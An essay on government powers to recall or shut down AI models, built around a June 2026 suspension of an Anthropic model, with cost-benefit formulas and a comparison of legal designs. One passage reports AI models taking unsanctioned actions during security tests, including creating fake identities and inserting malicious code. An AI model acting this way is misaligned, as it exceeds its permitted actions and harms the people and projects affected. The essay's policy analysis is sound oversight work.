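Anthropic showed in June that a maker can end the use of a hosted model within hours, but some damage happens faster. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

An automatic trigger would be quicker, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far. But if it is too sensitive, it withdraws the model for no reason, and staff who see many false alarms start to ignore them. The researchers suggest a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering, and a high one for a shutdown.

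How much a recall achieves also depends on what else is available to the people it is meant to stop. A thief who has copied the weights can keep running the model, and an attacker who loses access to one hosted model may get the same help from another.

### Whether the threat makes developers careful

The threat of a recall gives developers a reason to be careful only if careful developers are less likely to lose their models. Suppose a recall would cost a developer $500 million. If officials recall 20% of careless developers' models and 5% of careful ones', being careful saves an expected $75 million, so the developer should be willing to spend up to that amount on testing and safeguards. If officials instead act on rumours and recall 18% of careful developers' models, being careful saves only $10 million. Developers would fear recalls at least as much in the second case, but they would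 spend far less on safety.

The June order worried investors. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that they might value AI companies less highly if the government could delay their best products. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target". The threat clearly matters financially, but a company can't respond by being more careful until it knows what officials count as careful.

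Some developers became more cautious over the summer. In August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) credited the Hugging Face incident with changing how the companies thought about safety. Fear of a shutdown may have contributed, though there is no public evidence that the June letter made any developer test more thoroughly before a launch. Anthropic's stricter classifier is not evidence of this, because the company built it to get its models back.

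O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that pulls its own model may lose customers to a less cautious rival. A recall power that applied to every developer could reduce that loss, because officials could also recall rivals' models with the same flaw. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in June to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, so Anthropic's competitors could keep selling theirs.

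### A test for a single recall

Whoever is considering a recall can compare the harm it would prevent with the harm it would cause. The recall is worth ordering when

p × H × e > C

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, and H is the harm the model would then do if it stayed on. e is the share of that harm the recall would prevent, given the substitutes available to attackers, and C is the loss to the people and organisations that depend on the model. The figures below are invented.

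| Case | p | H | e | Expected harm prevented | C | Worth ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling June 2026 | 10% | $5 billion | 5% | $25 million | $100 million | no |
| Severe, unique danger | 30% | $200 billion | 60% | $36 billion | $5 billion | yes |

In the case resembling June, e is low because weaker models can find the same flaws, and C is fairly low because users have had the model for only three days and can go back to an older one. In the severe case, the model might be the only one that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. C is 50 times higher there because businesses have built on the model for a year, but the recall is still clearly worthwhile.

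Much of the June dispute was about different terms in this formula. Anthropic was arguing that e was low when it said other models could do the same things, and David Sacks was arguing that H was high when he called the model a cyberweapon, so both could have been right. In the first row, the recall becomes worthwhile if e rises above 20%, so officials most needed to know how much Fable 5 added to the tools attackers already had. The test on unpatched software that thezvi proposed would have helped measure that.

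The answer can also change within days. An official who guessed on Friday evening that e was 50% would have expected to prevent $250 million of harm, and would have been right to act. If tests then showed that e was 5%, the official should have restored the model. Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so the government had some reason to keep its estimate higher at first, but less reason after two weeks in which it could have run wider tests.

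A recall also has to beat the best narrower measure. Suppose that in the severe case a new filter would prevent $30 billion of harm, half the total, and cost users $0.5 billion. A full recall would prevent another $6 billion of harm but cost users another $4.5 billion. The recall is still worth ordering, but its net advantage is $1.5 billion over the filter, compared with $31 billion over doing nothing.

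These figures also help in judging whether the power is worth having when officials will sometimes misuse it. A mistaken recall like the one in the first row produces a net loss of $75 million. The recall in the severe case produces a net gain of $31 billion, enough to offset the losses from about 400 such mistakes.

That calculation overstates the power's value, because many developers would switch off a plainly catastrophic model without an order. If they did so in nine cases out of ten, the power would account for only a tenth of the gain, enough to offset about 40 mistakes. The mistakes would also do more harm as they accumulated, since foreign customers would leave and developers would stop sharing bad news. Even so, a government that can never recall a model relies on every developer to act in time, which can be a bad risk even if the severe case is not very likely.

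### Why dependence makes the threat less believable

Economists have long studied promises that the people who make them later have reason to break. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that tries to keep people from building houses on a flood plain by announcing that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so people who foresee this will build anyway.

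Governments have had the same trouble with banks that are too big to fail. In 1984 US regulators rescued Continental Illinois, and one of them told Congress they would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Creditors of those banks then had less reason to worry about the risks the banks took. In September 2008 the government let Lehman Brothers fail, but it rescued the insurer AIG the next day as panic spread.

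A widely used AI model could likewise become too important to recall. If p × H × e for some danger is $1 billion and C is $100 million a few days after launch, a recall is worthwhile and the threat of one is believable. After a year, C might be $2 billion, so officials would do better to leave the model on, and the developer would know it. If most users had tested a substitute, C might fall to $600 million, and the threat would be believable again.

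Officials may be even more tempted to leave a dangerous model running than to rescue a failing bank. A rescue requires them to find money, but a model stays on without any decision from them. If they order a recall, the disruption will be visible, but nobody can be sure what harm it prevented.

A developer can make its model harder to recall by quickly signing up hospitals and power companies on cheap long contracts. Those customers may then decide that a recall will never happen and choose not to pay for a backup, which increases the damage a recall would do. But if most customers have backups, a recall does less damage, so officials are more likely to order one when it is needed, and this gives each customer a good reason to keep its backup ready.

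A business pays the full cost of its own backup for an AI model, but part of the benefit goes to everyone else, because a threat to shut the model down is more believable when its users can manage without it. Businesses will therefore prepare less than they should unless someone requires them to, as EU law already does for important services at financial firms.

Planning for a recall may not be enough. After 2008, US law required the largest banks to write "living wills", plans for failing without a public rescue. Credit Suisse had a similar plan, but when it neared collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities judged the plan too risky to use and arranged a sale to UBS with state support. AI customers can make a recall less frightening to officials by regularly moving real work to a substitute, which gives them recent evidence of what would break.

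A developer's losses matter too, because the developer may be the first to know about the danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could form a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do, to cover part of the loss when one of them has to pull a model. They also advise adding exceptions to contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, so that a company doesn't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model. Insurance could weaken the incentive to avoid the danger, but a club could limit that problem by paying only members that had tested properly and acted promptly.

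The US government also depends on AI models. In early June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, it told agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American personnel rely on. An army can reasonably object to a supplier switching off its equipment, but the more the government relies on a model, the harder it will find it to judge that model's danger impartially. The article also points out that a week later the government made Anthropic disable AI that allied governments relied on, which the memorandum says no company should be able to do to the United States.

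### How June 2026 affected credibility

After the June suspension, a developer could no longer assume that the government would hesitate to act against a leading American company, or that switching off a model used around the world would take weeks.

But the order was unusually easy to give, because so few customers depended on the model. We can infer little from the episode about what officials would do after customers had depended on a model for a year. Rozenshtein thought at the time that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If so, C affected the government's decisions even in a case where C was small.

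A threat can improve safety only if people also believe that officials will act when the danger is real, and the June order did little to strengthen that belief. The facts were in dispute, and the government published no test results. It sent the letter only to Anthropic, although other companies sold models that could do the same tasks. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but that model was new, so no customer lost anything they already had.

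Later events made the June order look more arbitrary. By August the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. Neither government appears to have recalled either model in response. There may have been good reasons not to, since these were tests and a recall might have prevented little. Still, a developer comparing the two episodes would struggle to tell what leads to a shutdown.

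The events in June made a shutdown more believable and its timing less predictable. That gives customers a good reason to prepare but developers only a weak reason to be careful.

### Favouritism and hidden flaws

If every developer breaks a rule, officials can choose whom to punish. AI Village points out that a demand for perfect resistance to jailbreaks would be such a rule. An official who wanted to hurt a particular company would only need someone to find a new jailbreak for its model.

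R Street makes the political objection most forcefully. It describes Anthropic as a disfavoured company and warns that any future administration can now use the June order as a tool against a developer that becomes inconvenient, without showing actual harm. The company was already in court over its Pentagon blacklisting, which a federal judge in California later called unlawful retaliation. That ruling shows that the worry about political motives is more than speculation, though it doesn't prove that the June letter was retaliation too.

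A purely political recall would usually have a low p or a low e. If officials had to publish their estimates, outsiders could see this, and a company could ask why officials hadn't recalled a rival's model with the same results. Officials sometimes need to keep the evidence secret, because describing a jailbreak helps people use it. They could still show the evidence to a few cleared experts outside the government.

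The power could also make developers less honest. A company that tests its model thoroughly may find the flaw that gets the model recalled, so it has a reason to test less and have nothing to report. Outsiders' reports may also be unreliable, because customers who depend on a model have a reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak and competitors have a reason to exaggerate one. R Street expects that rules that seem arbitrary will invite gaming and selective compliance.

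Aviation offers a partial remedy. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless there was an accident or a crime. An AI regulator could similarly promise developers time to fix flaws they report early, with the dangerous ability switched off in the meantime. It would reserve sudden recalls for flaws that are too dangerous to leave for even a few days or that the developer has concealed.

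### Who should hold the power

California nearly required AI developers to be able to shut down certain models. The state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every version of it under the developer's control. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would also have had to be able to shut down their customers' work.

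The bill dealt with several of the problems that arose in June. It required each developer to describe in advance the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown, to have outside auditors check its compliance every year, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also protected employees who reported dangers. Unusually, the bill mentioned the people who depend on a model. A developer shutting one down had to consider, "as appropriate", whether the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. That duty was weak because it required no notice and no tested backup, but it would have given a hospital or power company grounds to ask what the developer had planned.

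Under the bill, only a court could have ordered a shutdown, and the attorney general would have had to ask it for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat.

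The bill also built a version of e into its definition of "critical harm". The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources, but it did not count other large models as sources. Anthropic could therefore probably not have defended Fable 5 by pointing to GPT-5.5, assuming the bill covered both. This rule is a sensible way to stop each developer from excusing its model by pointing to the others, provided the state acts against all of them, because recalling just one would still achieve little.

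Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise the shutdown duty. The June evidence partly supports his point about size, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show that small models are as dangerous in general. SB 53, the law California passed instead, is narrower and sets no standards for developers' safety plans, according to the California State Assembly's bill analysis.

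Two days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he asked for a federal power to stop dangerous models. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. He proposed compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism.

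Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, sets out options for limiting this power. An agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing risk report, an unqualified or poorly informed evaluator, or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. It might have to go to court first, though an urgent measure could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it. The agency would have to treat models with equivalent abilities alike.

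These limits would have ruled out most of what Anthropic objected to in June. They could also leave the agency unable to respond to a danger that appears after release. In the strictest version, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, so if a customer found a serious jailbreak, it would have to wait until the developer or an independent evaluator confirmed the danger. The framework requires full risk reports only every six months. Congress could fix this by letting the agency order a special evaluation within days. Anthropic's enforcement proposals don't mention users who would lose a model.

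Anthropic would benefit from some rules more than others. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework would apply only to developers with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, so it would not burden a small start-up, but it could slow a company growing towards those thresholds.

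OpenAI had published a milder proposal eight days earlier. The evaluator it proposed could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An evaluator without that power is harder to misuse, and its reports could still inform customers and courts. But if a developer ignored the reports, somebody else would have to act.

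Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before releasing a model and could lose that permission afterwards. The main advantage is that officials could refuse a model before it has any customers to harm, when C is close to zero for them and a threat to refuse is easy to believe. Licensing would also give officials test results to consult in an emergency. But it could delay useful models, favour companies with large legal departments and give politicians many more decisions to influence. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should decide whether to have a licensing system and set its standards and process.

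A well-designed shutdown power needs a fast first decision and an independent second one. For example, one agency could suspend a model for up to seven days if it put its evidence in writing, including how comparable models performed. A standing panel of outside experts would repeat the tests during that week, and the suspension would end automatically unless a judge extended it. Under these rules, the government would have had to justify its order by 19 June.

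The board proposed in California's bill is a possible starting point for the panel. It would have had nine members, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, none of whom could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But the board would have approved regulations rather than reviewed shutdowns, and the officials who appointed its members could also have dismissed them. A panel that reviews shutdowns would need members with fixed terms.

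| Design | Who decides | What they have to show | Speed | Protection for dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Commerce Department | risk of use by military intelligence | hours | none |
| SB 1047 | the developer, or a judge at the attorney general's request | the developer's own conditions, or a violation of the law | hours for the developer, longer in court | developer considers critical infrastructure |
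| Anthropic's framework | an agency, possibly through a court | one of the listed violations | slow, with a possible urgent measure | none specified |
| Licensing | a licensing agency | failure to meet the licence conditions | depends on the licence | strongest before release |
| Seven-day suspension | an agency, then a judge | written evidence that a panel can test | hours | automatic end date |

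The seven-day suspension would have weaknesses. An agency might renew the order each time it expired, so the law would have to require new evidence for each renewal. Judges may defer to officials who say that lives are at stake, and some dangers will take longer than a week to test. Even so, the suspension would let the government act as fast as it did in June while making a mistaken or political order much harder to sustain.

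### Models that stay inside the company

A recall ends customers' access, but the company may keep using the model internally. In August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model for programming, agent work and generating data. The company called it "Model 2" and had no plans to release it, Axios reported.

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen sources. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some insiders doubted that this would be enough and wanted the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

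Dependence is a particularly bad problem when a company uses a model to write its code and speed up its research, because the company is both the main dependent and the only party able to switch the model off. Its executives would bear most of the losses from a shutdown, while much of the harm from leaving the model running would fall on other people.

SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown would have covered internal models, because it included training and every covered model under the developer's control. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones, but it doesn't make clear whether an agency could restrict their use. Congress could settle this by extending the seven-day suspension to internal use, with an exception for the staff and tests needed to investigate the danger.
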